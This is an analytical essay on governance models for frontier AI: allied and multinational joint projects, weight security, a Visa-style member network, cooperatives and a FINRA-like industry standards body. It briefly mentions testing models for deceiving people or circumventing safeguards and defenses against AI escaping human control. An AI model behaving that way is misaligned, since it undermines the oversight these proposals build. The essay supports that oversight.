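The ban is the weak point. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what it took to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. MacAskill's limit is a thousand times higher. Better algorithms also let developers get more from the same computing power, so the consortium would have to keep lowering its limit and police more and more computers. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge this, and explicitly leave aside whether governments would ever agree to a moratorium. They also acknowledge that a single center might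 slow safety research by leaving less room for different approaches, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative.

The United States and China might both sponsor MAGIC. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, because of the military uses of AI and the risk of espionage. Belfield prefers a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies. It would start with a pilot that trains one frontier model, grow if that went well, and gradually absorb the remaining private and national projects.

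Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter program, in which the United States led, allies shared the cost, and a country's contribution affected how much technology and subcontracting work it received. The program is notorious for delays and cost overruns. Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions in an AI partnership after informing or consulting its allies. An ally that objected could complain or leave, but would have no vote.

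This gives allies less formal influence than MacAskill's design does. But in both, their actual influence depends largely on what they can withhold, such as chip-making equipment, researchers, energy and money. Belfield compares private, national and allied projects on seven qualities and ranks the allied one first on five, including safety and legitimacy. It ranks second on security, behind the national project, and last on feasibility. The rankings are Belfield's judgment, and a project in which one government decides everything may not deserve first place for resistance to misuse.

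Some countries may want a joint project to protect them from the United States. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership without either the United States or China. Its members would be "bridge powers", countries with researchers, data and computers but not enough of them to stay at the frontier alone. Without the partnership, they could end up depending on foreign models that the supplier might restrict or withdraw. Appointed managers would run the partnership under the member states' oversight, with a few core sites and computing spread among the members.

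A joint project would have difficulty reaching the necessary scale. The blueprint estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. It projects that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading computer cluster $20.6 billion. A group of rich countries could afford that, but keeping up would cost far more because a frontier program needs many experiments as well as the final training run. The blueprint warns that the method behind its cost figures has serious limitations.

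Abecassis and colleagues do not expect the partnership to match American spending. They would focus on new algorithms and on reliable models for industries that cannot tolerate errors, and they hope to recruit researchers who are uneasy about corporate laboratories. They count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. This includes people who moved to California long ago. They might have a reason to return, but the count does not show how many would. The partnership would still need American chips.

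Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who co-wrote the blueprint, had earlier proposed a less centralized design. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) suggested a network of nonprofit laboratories in several countries, independent of governments, that would work together on protecting democracy and human rights and on defenses against AI systems that escape human control. In a short summary, *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, Bengio writes that the network should have strong international and democratic governance and avoid both a single point of failure and too much concentration of power.

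If one laboratory in Bengio's network fails or falls under a government's control, the others can continue, which is an advantage over MAGIC's single facility. But sharing the most capable models among the laboratories creates more places to defend, while keeping each model in one place gives up some of the protection against failure. The plan seems better suited to research on defenses, which the laboratories can share widely, than to developing a single frontier model.

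Existing collaborations resemble parts of these plans. Abecassis and colleagues point to the Trillion Parameter Consortium, in which supercomputing centers and laboratories develop very large models for science and engineering. They also cite work by the French computing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol on federated learning, in which each center trains on its own data and contributes to a shared model without handing over the data. These efforts pool research and computers but do not give a group of governments joint ownership of a frontier model or a vote on whether to release one.

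### Khan and the centrifuge designs

More partners mean more people with access to secrets, and more governments that might protect them badly. Suppose that each of *n* partners holds a complete copy of a model and has the same independent chance *p* of losing it to a spy. The chance that at least one copy gets out is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With an illustrative *p* of 5%, this is 5% for one country, 14% for three and 37% for nine. It rises with the number of countries for any such risk.

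The best-known case is Urenco, a joint company that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany founded to enrich uranium in centrifuges. The same process can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, went to work for one of Urenco's Dutch contractors in May 1972. According to Laufer (2005), in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, Khan visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week of starting, without official clearance. The security check on him had been light. Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club* reports that Khan filled out a questionnaire, claimed he planned to become a Dutch citizen and listed his South African wife as Dutch.

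In September 1974, four months after India's first nuclear test, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer help. Late that year the Dutch partner asked Khan to translate the designs of two advanced German centrifuges, and he had unsupervised access to them for 16 days. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and the names of nearly 100 suppliers. Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978, in centrifuges adapted from one of the German designs. Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran and Libya and was suspected of supplying North Korea.

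A Dutch security failure exposed German secrets to Khan. Urenco's rules should have prevented this, since a joint commission of the three countries had to approve any outsider who worked on the project. *Part 1: the Khan Affair* (2021), which summarizes a file from the British national archives, says that a Dutch security officer never told the commission about Khan and later had to retire over it. Khan was also allowed to take documents home. The file records the view of the British government, which had an interest in blaming its partner, but Laufer's account also describes Khan visiting the plant without clearance and with his employers' consent.

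The partners were also slow to warn one another. In January 1980 a British member of parliament asked why the Dutch had taken four years to report the breach. The prime minister replied that a confidential Dutch report had examined how far officials understood the significance of Khan's activities (Hansard, 1980). Laufer adds that American intelligence officers twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan because they wanted to keep watching him.

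These facts support the objection, but they do not show that three separate national programs would have been safer. The National Security Archive describes the earlier German and Dutch centrifuge programs as unclassified and uncontrolled, and Brazil had already bought several machines. Khan might have found it easier to get the secrets under those conditions. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) also reports that the three governments tightened protection after agents of Pakistan and Iraq had stolen Urenco's technology.

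Secrets leak from national projects too. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen, passed Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union. His case supports the argument against including allies, but several of the other spies were American. A purely American AI project would not be safe from theft either. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) argues that protecting model weights from foreign adversaries would take a level of security that no one has yet achieved.

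A joint project compares more favorably with companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organization RAND that companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. RAND also defined five levels of security. When Belfield wrote in 2024, no AI company had reached the third, which would probably stop criminal gangs and insiders but not leading state spies. A joint project could get help from intelligence agencies, vet staff strictly and use isolated computers, though researchers might dislike these conditions enough to leave.

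The number of copies of the model's weights also matters more than the number of partners. Belfield would keep the computers in the United States and put American security services in charge of them, so an ally could share the costs and use the model without holding its weights. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest giving full technical access to a small group of founders and less to everyone else. Intelsat, by contrast, shared its technical data with all members. Limiting access makes partners more dependent on whoever holds the model.

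A thief who steals weights needs only enough chips to run them, while Khan needed factories, suppliers and more than two years. But a stolen model may be out of date within months, while the centrifuge designs were still useful to Libya 25 years later. A joint AI project would therefore have less time to respond to a theft, but it could recover some of its advantage if it kept improving its models.

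### If the host takes over

Partners also have to worry that the country hosting the computers will shut them out. During the Second World War, Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project. Belfield notes that the United States excluded them from its decisions and, after the war, denied them access to the bomb. A host about to acquire AGI would be much more tempted to exclude its partners, and they could do little to enforce a treaty if the host's soldiers controlled the data centers.

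MacAskill would place half of the computing power outside the United States and add two technical safeguards. One is to encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that no one could unlock them without the agreement of six of the nine. A standard technique, Shamir's secret sharing, could do this with the decryption key. Take the key *s* as the constant term of a polynomial with random coefficients:

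*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

Each founder receives one point on the curve. Any six points determine the whole polynomial and therefore *s*, while five reveal nothing about it. (The arithmetic takes place in a finite set of numbers, so that partial knowledge does not narrow the range.)

This protects against thieves as well as hosts. If each founder again has an independent 5% chance of losing its share, a spy has about a one-in-a-million chance of collecting six or more. If all nine founders held full copies, the chance of losing at least one would be 37%.

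But the scheme protects the model only while it is in storage. Computers need the weights to run the model, and a host with physical control of the machines may be able to copy the weights while it runs. A project that serves millions of users would run its model almost all the time. Special hardware could keep the weights encrypted until they reached the chip, but the members would have to trust that hardware to withstand a state that could take the machines apart.

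The other safeguard is a set of kill switches that the leaders of all the founding countries could use to shut down the data centers. If each leader could act alone, even the smallest founder could stop the whole project, a power it does not have under the voting rules, and a hacker would only need to break into one government's system. Requiring several leaders to agree would reduce both problems, but would also give a host country more time to disable the switches. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept kill switches and mentions a milder version, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those.

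Belfield describes a related control on the chips themselves. A frontier training run would not start until all the parties had approved it cryptographically, much as Bostrom would let foreign governments hold keys to a company's data centers. The hardware for this still needs research, and it has to work without making the chips much slower or more expensive.

Allies could also retaliate by withholding chips and chip-making machines. MacAskill counts on this threat to get the United States to join the project. The threat would be less effective later, since the United States could stockpile chips or build its own factories. Belfield also doubts that East Asian allies would defy the country that defends them against China. Threats to future supplies would matter even less if the host needed only the chips it had already seized.

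Moving the project would change which country could seize it. A neutral host such as Singapore would be less able to exploit a stolen model, but also less able to resist a larger state that wanted it. The bridge powers would keep their computers outside American control, though one member could still seize the machines on its own soil. Spreading the computing among several members would limit what any one of them could take, but it would slow training and add more sites to guard.

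## Member-owned networks, from card networks to cooperatives

Members of a network share less than partners in a joint project because they jointly own only what works better when shared. The usual example is Visa, which its member banks owned until it became a publicly listed company.

### How Visa began

In the 1960s Bank of America ran a profitable credit card in California called BankAmericard, but banking rules kept it from opening branches in other states. It therefore licensed the card to other banks, which each paid $25,000 and a percentage of their card revenue. *Think of it as Money* (Stearns, 2007) reports that 254 banks held licenses and 6 million people carried the card by 1968.

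The system nearly collapsed that year. When a customer of one bank bought something from another bank's merchant, the merchant's bank collected its money before mailing the paper sales slip to the customer's bank, so it had no reason to hurry. Banks began to delay sending slips to one another, so customers went unbilled and thieves could use a stolen card for weeks. One banker told Stearns of a room the size of a warehouse, full of slips that no one could match to payments.

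The license contracts made this hard to fix. They included no fines and no way to settle disputes between banks, and Bank of America had to negotiate a new contract to change a rule. It could revoke a license, but was unlikely to because most licensees kept large deposits with it.

When a meeting of licensees broke down in argument in October 1968, Dee Hock, who managed a Seattle bank's card program, persuaded them to set up committees to study all of the system's problems. Hock writes in *The Chaordic Organization* (1995) that the committees found losses in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Stearns cites Federal Reserve studies that put losses on all bank cards at $115.5 million in 1970. Both figures are uncertain because banks had reasons to hide their losses.

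Hock and three colleagues then spent a week in a hotel in Sausalito, California, designing a replacement. *Dee Hock, crypto and the Chaordic Age*, Visa's own account, by Sheffield, credits Hock's reflections on brains and rainforests. The licensees' bargaining power probably mattered more. Bank of America resisted at first, but the licensees could have started a competing network or joined Interbank, the forerunner of Mastercard. Interbank was already a nonprofit cooperative of banks, and one of Hock's deputies recalled that Visa's first operating rules were almost a copy of Interbank's. In June 1970 the licensees became members of a new corporation, which later took the name Visa.

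### Votes, fees and expulsion

The corporation issued no stock. Banks held permanent membership rights that they could not sell, although a bank could sell its card business to another eligible institution. A bank's fees and votes rose with its card volume. Hock wanted merchants to be members too, but the banks feared that merchants would vote to lower their own fees.

Several rules limited the power of large banks. Each director had to come from a different bank. Eight regions chose one director each, the whole membership elected five more, and the smallest banks elected one. Any bank with more than 15% of sales could appoint its own director. The corporation's president, Hock, had a seat but could not chair the board. Changing the bylaws required the approval of 80% of the directors.

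Bank of America also received five special seats, which it gave up one at a time until it had one left. If those seats were in addition to the fifteen just described, Bank of America could at first block any bylaw change by itself, because a change needed the votes of 80% of the directors, or sixteen of twenty, and only fifteen directors held the other seats.

These rules did less to restrain Hock. Several people who worked with him told Stearns that Visa was effectively a dictatorship in its first decade. Chuck Russell, who succeeded Hock, explained that "if you get a Board that is widely split, management runs the company." An AI network that balanced its laboratories against one another could have the same weakness.

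The main improvement on the old licenses was that members agreed to follow the rules "as they now exist or are hereafter modified." Visa could therefore tighten a rule without asking every bank to sign again. From late 1970 members also had to report their accounts, sales and bad debts each quarter. Visa compiled the figures so each bank could compare itself with the others, and Hock used them to press the directors of lagging banks.

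The bylaws that Visa (2007) drew up for its American network allowed two-thirds of the whole board to expel a bank for good cause, such as repeated or willful violations. If a bank's card program was unsafe, a single executive vice president could order it to post collateral or restrict its business. Members had to report fraud and open their books to auditors. The network's founding bylaws may have differed.

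A bank could resign from Visa on 120 days' notice, but it lost its rights and the use of the brand. According to American Banker's *A No Exit Strategy*, the board later approved heavy fees for any of the hundred largest debit card issuers that left or cut its volume by 10%. Visa wanted departing banks to pay their share of a legal settlement with merchants. Founders of an AI network would do well to agree on exit terms before anyone wants to leave.

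### One card payment

Suppose a customer buys a $100 coat with a card in 1971. The bank that gave the customer the card is the issuer, and the bank that signed up the shop is the acquirer.

1. If the price is above the shop's "floor limit", typically $50 or $100, the shop phones the acquirer for authorization. The acquirer contacts the issuer, which checks the account and a list of stolen cards. This takes five to twenty minutes.
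2. The shop deposits the sales slip. At the average discount of the time, 3.5%, the acquirer credits it with $96.50.
3. The acquirer sends the slip to the issuer, which pays $98.05. The issuer keeps $1.95 as an interchange fee, at the rate Visa set that year, and the acquirer is left with $1.55.
4. The issuer bills the customer for $100 and takes the risk that the customer won't pay.

Visa later moved these messages to computers, but the roles are much the same. Bill Sheedy, a Visa adviser, explained to the US Senate that banks still issue the cards and sign up the merchants (*Statement of Bill Sheedy*, 2024).

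A card network sets rules for the banks and makes each acquirer, the bank that handles a merchant's card payments, responsible for its merchants. The acquirer writes the rules into its own contracts with them, so the network does not need a contract with each merchant. When someone breaks a rule, the network mainly has to decide who should bear the loss.

| What happens | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
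| The shop skips authorization above its floor limit, and the card is stolen | The shop |
| The issuer authorizes a purchase on a stolen card | The issuer |
| The name signed on the slip is not the name on the card | The shop or the acquirer |
| The goods never arrive | The acquirer, which can try to recover the money from the shop |

An issuer that thinks the other side is at fault can issue a chargeback, which reverses the payment and adds a penalty fee. The acquirer can contest it once. If they still disagree, Visa arbitrates for a fee, and the loser of a large case can appeal as far as Visa's board. People who worked on these disputes told Stearns that perhaps a dozen a week reached arbitration, less than 0.1% of all chargebacks. The process was not always fair, because small banks sometimes paid doubtful claims from powerful issuers rather than investigate them.

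Visa rarely had to consider expelling a member because most failures already carried a financial penalty. Garrido-Merchán found this kind of graduated penalty underdeveloped in AI commons.

### A Visa for AI laboratories

The comparison with AI is usually brief. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, a set of governance proposals for frontier companies, describes early Visa in a few sentences as an example of how shared ownership can create trust, but does not work out an AI version. Extending Visa's rules to AI would give roughly the following design.

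The members would be laboratories that train frontier models. They would keep their own weights, staff and customers, and jointly own a small organization that set tests and held the results, incident reports and rules about who may use which capabilities. Cloud companies would agree by contract to check with this organization before running a member's model. Releasing a model would then work somewhat like a card payment:

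1. A laboratory trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power and submits it for testing.
2. The shared organization records the results and any conditions, for example that only vetted customers may use the model for virology.
3. A cloud company looks up the model before running it for customers, as a shop asks for authorization.
4. If the model has not passed, the cloud company refuses to run it. If the model has passed and later proves dangerous, the organization changes the record and every cloud company stops running it.
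5. After an incident, arbitrators work out which step failed. A laboratory that hid a test result pays for the damage, and so does a cloud company that skipped the check. If everyone followed the rules, a fund that all members pay into covers the loss, much as Visa guarantees payment when an issuer fails.

Chip suppliers could apply a similar check earlier, by filling large orders only for members in good standing. A cloud company could also ask for approval before renting out enough computing power for a frontier training run.

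This design would let a laboratory warn its rivals about an attack without showing them its weights or training methods. Enforcement could also be fast, because cloud companies already measure what their customers use and can cut off a model in minutes, whereas a court or a treaty body might take months. The organization would need little money, since it would not train anything.

Criminals learned Visa's floor limits and made many purchases just below them. A laboratory could likewise train a model slightly under the computing threshold, or change an approved model after testing. The organization would need to inspect some smaller models at random.

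Pressure to avoid disputes could also weaken the tests. Visa's rules required shops to compare the customer's signature with the one on the card, but banks argued over what counted as a match. Visa eventually settled this by requiring only matching names, even if the handwriting was completely different. That made arbitration easier but did less to stop thieves. AI laboratories might similarly come to prefer tests with clear results over tests that detect the dangers they care about.

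Expulsion would be harder to manage among a few laboratories than among hundreds of banks. Hansmann's argument suggests that co-owners are too lenient with one another, but if only three companies made the leading models, two of them could also gain a great deal by expelling the third, and antitrust authorities would have good reason to object. Outside directors would help with both problems. CU Times' *Visa Implementing Board Changes* (2005) reports that Visa planned a board of eight outside directors and seven from member banks. An AI network should probably have an outside majority from the start, at least for decisions about discipline.

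The cloud companies might be reluctant enforcers. One laboratory has promised $250 billion to a provider, which gives that provider a strong reason not to cut the laboratory off. Bank of America was in a similar position with its licensees' deposits. Google trains frontier models and runs the data centers that serve them, so for its models the enforcer and the member would be the same company. A fine for each skipped check would be more credible than a threat to end the relationship.

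### What laboratories do not need from one another

Banks joined Visa because a card was more useful if other banks' merchants accepted it. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows argued that such networks are good at policing themselves because banks, merchants and cardholders all need payments to go through. Stearns's sources estimated that at most about 5% of transactions in the late 1960s involved two different banks, so banks were partly betting that such transactions would become more common. But a bank that left would have lost the chance to offer a card that worked across the country.

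A laboratory can sell its model without its rivals' help. Its product does not improve when another laboratory joins the network, and if it leaves, it can still reach its customers unless the cloud companies turn it away. The leading laboratory also has less to fear than Bank of America did, because its rivals can't take away part of its service by joining another network.

Card fraud cost the banks themselves money, and they could see the amount in their accounts within weeks. Much of the harm from an AI model would instead fall on outsiders, and the laboratory might not learn that its model was involved. Nor could a cyberattack be undone the way a chargeback returns the money from a fraudulent payment.

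Visa could also rely on public supervision. To join its American network, most institutions had to be eligible for federal deposit insurance. If a regulator restricted a bank's operations, the bank had to send Visa the order within 14 days. Congress has not given AI laboratories a comparable supervisor, so an AI network would have to gather for itself much of the kind of information that bank examiners gathered about Visa's members.

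Customers might create the mutual need that is missing. Merchants accepted any card with the BankAmericard design, whichever bank had issued it, because they trusted the guarantee behind the mark. If hospitals, insurers and government agencies bought only models that carried an AI network's mark, a laboratory that lost the mark would lose those customers. This is probably the best argument for the design if no law requires membership. But buyers have no influence over a model that a laboratory uses only for its own research.

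### SWIFT

Banks share still less through SWIFT, a cooperative in Belgium that 239 banks founded in 1973. SWIFT carries the messages that tell banks to make cross-border payments, but it does not hold or lend their money. Members own its shares, which SWIFT periodically reallocates according to how much each member uses the service. No country has more than two of the 25 board seats. Central banks, led by Belgium's, oversee the cooperative, and governments have pressed it to disconnect sanctioned banks.

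SWIFT is a good model for the part of an AI network that handles information. Laboratories could own a secure channel for incident reports and test results and pay for it according to how much they use it. They would not have to agree on which models were safe enough to release, so competitors with different views on safety could still join. Without that agreement, however, members would be free to ignore the information they received.

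Allocating ownership by use would work less well. A laboratory that sent more incident reports would get more shares, even if it sent them because its models caused more trouble. Equal votes, or votes for the hospitals and infrastructure operators that receive the warnings, would make more sense.

### Workers, users and data contributors as owners

Visa and SWIFT are cooperatives whose members are businesses. Other proposals would give power over AI companies to people who work for them, use their products or supply their data.

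The *Shared Code* proposals mostly concern a voice in decisions and a binding mission, rather than full cooperative ownership. The Collective Intelligence Project suggests works councils and board seats for employees, as in Germany. It also points to Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that gave employees stock with ten times the votes of ordinary shares when it went public in 2021.

Employees are well placed to notice a rushed safety test. But they may also own stock that would gain value from a successful release, and the Collective Intelligence Project concedes that they can't be relied on to serve the public when they stand to gain this way. Under Hansmann's theory, a shared interest in the share price makes it easier for employees to govern a firm together, but it also gives them a reason to put a release ahead of safety.

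Users and other members of the public would take part through a council, perhaps with rotating members. The council could have a seat on the company's board or a contractual right to review certain decisions, and its rulings could be binding or advisory. Separate juries of experts would judge whether a model's social effects had exceeded a limit. These bodies could give outsiders influence without requiring them to buy a company, but the company would still own the weights and could withhold the most important decisions from the council.

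The proposals also include a perpetual purpose trust, which owns a company to serve a stated mission. The clothing company Patagonia adopted this kind of structure. Alternatively, an outside organization could hold a "golden share" that let it block specified violations of the mission. This could protect a safety rule better than a membership vote, since members can change their minds when the rule becomes burdensome. However, a trust is governed by a document and its trustees, so it does little for people who want a say in decisions.

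People who supply training data could form a cooperative, which seems better suited to negotiating with laboratories than to owning one. The Associated Press, which local newspapers formed in the mid-19th century to share news, is an encouraging precedent. A newspaper that left lost access to the others' stories. Writers or patients could pool new data and license it to laboratories on agreed conditions. They would have less bargaining power over data that laboratories had already copied, and any one person's contribution would be too small for a laboratory to miss.

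### Raising frontier-scale capital

A leading computer cluster costs $20.6 billion in the bridge powers' blueprint. Dividing that cost equally among different kinds of owners gives a sense of the difficulty. The numbers of workers and users are illustrative, and 23,000 is the number of institutions that belonged to Visa when Hock wrote in 1995.

| Owners | Number | Each owner's share |
|---|---|---|
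| Workers at one laboratory | 5,000 | $4.1 million |
| Member institutions | 23,000 | $896,000 |
| Users | 100 million | $206 |

Workers could not pay this themselves. Users might be able to pay their share, about $17 a month for a year, but a new cooperative would have no model to offer them, and each would do better to wait and see whether the others paid. The cooperative would also need money to replace the cluster after some years and to cover staff, electricity and failed experiments.

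Visa avoided this problem because its members paid for the expensive parts. Each bank financed its own loans to cardholders, while the shared corporation handled rules, advertising and computers. Hock writes that his staff built a prototype of the communications system in ninety days for less than $25,000. In *One From Many*, he reports that Visa had 21,000 owner-members and $3.2 trillion in annual purchases by 2004, but this growth came largely from the members' own money and customers. A cooperative that trained a frontier model would have to fund the expensive part, training, through the shared organization.

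It could borrow, but the Collective Intelligence Project notes that a purpose trust usually needs positive cash flow before it can take on debt or equity, and that most frontier laboratories were not yet breaking even at the time of writing. The project adds that investors are wary of unfamiliar structures, which is a bigger obstacle for a new company than for an established one like Anthropic.

Large customers might solve part of this. A group of hospitals, universities and manufacturers could sign ten-year contracts to buy computing and AI services, and a bank could lend against those contracts. This would work best for a cooperative whose members already spend heavily on AI. The members would bear a serious risk, because they would have to keep paying even if the cooperative's model fell behind.

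A cooperative could also sell shares that carry a claim on profits but no votes. MacAskill's treaty would give companies that invest in a joint project the same terms. Outside investors in the cooperative would then supply most of the money, and would probably demand a high return and some protection against members voting to lower prices or postpone a release. Those protections could give investors some control over the cooperative, which would have trouble refusing them if it urgently needed another $20 billion.

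Hiring would be difficult too. Visa's employees received no equity and, in Hock's words, "mediocre salaries". A laboratory that could not offer stock would have to either persuade researchers to accept much less money or pay them much more in cash, which would add to the capital it needed.

A cooperative could spend far less by starting with a model whose weights are already public. Its members could adapt the model to their own work, own the computers that ran it and decide how it used their data. However, the best public models are weaker than the leading ones, and members would depend on another organization to keep publishing new weights. This might be worthwhile for a group of hospitals or newspapers that mainly wanted control over their own tools, but it would give them no say over what the frontier companies built.

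## An industry body that sets and enforces safety rules

US federal law requires nearly every brokerage to belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for brokers, inspects them and can bar them from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency for financial markets, supervises FINRA. A brokerage generally can't leave FINRA and stay in business, whereas an AI laboratory could leave a member-owned network and go on selling its models. During 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a body similar to FINRA for frontier AI, but so far it has neither legal backing nor a supervisor.

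### How FINRA works

The SEC has relied on self-regulatory organizations since 1934. Thomas (2026) explains this system in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* to argue for an AI version. Stock exchanges are self-regulatory organizations, and a company that wants to sell shares can choose the exchange whose rules suit it. Brokers don't have this choice, because every brokerage firm and registered representative must join FINRA, another self-regulatory organization. FINRA's rules therefore bind at least one side of almost every securities trade in the country.

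Members' fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is nearly as large as the SEC's. Its roughly 3,000 member firms pay an average of about $430,000 each, so losing one average member would barely affect the budget. If a dozen AI companies split the same budget equally, each would pay $108 million. They could afford it, but unless the law made the fees compulsory, a body that angered one of them would risk losing 8% of its income.

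The SEC controls how FINRA governs itself, and currently requires that most directors come from outside the industry. FINRA drafts the rules on matters such as record-keeping, supervision of employees, fraud and the treatment of customers. A minor rule takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A major revision goes out for public comment first and needs the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months.

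FINRA also monitors its members, examines their operations and investigates suspected violations. It can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or bar it from the business for good. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. If FINRA does nothing, the SEC can bring a case itself.

Visa also had rules, audits and fines, but they were based on contracts that a bank could end by resigning. There is no more lenient competitor for a broker to join if FINRA expels it.

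### Hassabis's proposal and the stalled executive order

Thomas argued for an AI version in April 2026. In June Google proposed one called "FARO", according to Thomas's follow-up article in Lawfare. AI companies also gained a reason to want a more predictable regulator that month, when the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI made significant changes to another model at the government's request. Both companies called these steps excessive, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted in Claims Journal. A June 2 executive order had set up voluntary government reviews of powerful models, lasting up to 30 days before release. The administration announced in August that it had finished the framework for these reviews but did not publish it, according to Fortune (2026).

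Hassabis published the best-known version of this idea, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on July 14. The United States would create a standards body under federal oversight, with a board that included independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would provide most of the money, which would have to cover high salaries and enough computing power for large-scale tests. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories on tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It would also look for signs that a model was deceiving people or trying to get around its safeguards.

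Hassabis proposes updating the tests perhaps every quarter. The laboratories would help write them at first, and the body would later develop secret tests of its own so that nobody could train a model to pass them. If the situation became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

Companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were reliable, or by when. Bengio accepted the practical reasons for a voluntary start but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system, according to Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026). Amodei's proposed federal agency could block releases from its first day (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

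Hassabis would use benchmark scores to decide which models count as frontier models. This would keep small but efficient models from escaping review, as they could under a computing threshold. But benchmark scores are available only after training and usually come from the developer, whereas a developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before training starts. The review would also miss models that a laboratory uses only internally, as would Amodei's June proposal.

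The idea quickly attracted support. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, who later attacked Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, preferred it to direct government regulation.

Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the administration had a similar plan, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop it and that the new regulator would report to the SEC, but they left open how the body would raise money and what it would test. Kahn says the SEC was chosen because it is the only agency with explicit legal authority to supervise self-regulatory organizations. But the Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises one for futures traders, and the Federal Trade Commission supervises one for horse racing. Congress could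 therefore choose an agency that knows more about computers than the SEC does.

The plan then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, which cites two people who had seen a draft order for a self-regulatory organization. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Politico report that Mark Zuckerberg raised concerns about a national regulator in a call to President Trump in the week of August 17. By early September the administration was also considering a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's.

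Even a signed order would probably not have achieved the hardest part, which is making private companies join and pay for a private regulator. A president can direct federal agencies, but Congress would have to pass a law to require this of companies.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's idea, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most of the information published about the body since then comes from anonymous sources.

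Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing an industry safety body before Amodei called for a slowdown on September 12, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that the companies had first wanted federal oversight but gave up on it for the time being when the draft order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

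*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's longer Chinese summary of the September 24 report, blames opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved.

They reportedly want the Authority to do four things:

- support outside testing of models before release
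- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- spell out how laboratories should carry out promises they have already made
- certify independent auditors

The working group had not decided whether the Authority should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but several members doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complex models. The group had discussed candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, among them Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluation group METR. It had not yet approached all the candidates.

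Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of reviews, though the Authority could include them if their models became capable enough. Meta did sign a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, along with Musk and leaders of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. The accord recommends internal controls, a dedicated safety team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). The signers also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could either give the Authority more members or make it redundant.

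By early December the companies had not announced a launch, a board, a list of members or any enforcement powers.

The industry already has a shared safety organization, the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023. It helps members coordinate how they manage risks. Thomas said in April that every major frontier laboratory except Musk's xAI was a member.

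| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as reported | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal securities law | None | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for brokers | Voluntary, on terms not yet decided | Voluntary |
| Money | Compulsory fees | Probably the laboratories | Its members |
| Board | Mostly independent directors, under SEC rules | Not yet chosen | Its members |
| Rules | Binding, subject to SEC approval or reversal | Common standards | Shared practices |
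| Checks | FINRA's own examiners | Certified auditors, and perhaps its own tests | No inspections |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | None announced | None |
| Supervisor | The SEC | None | None |

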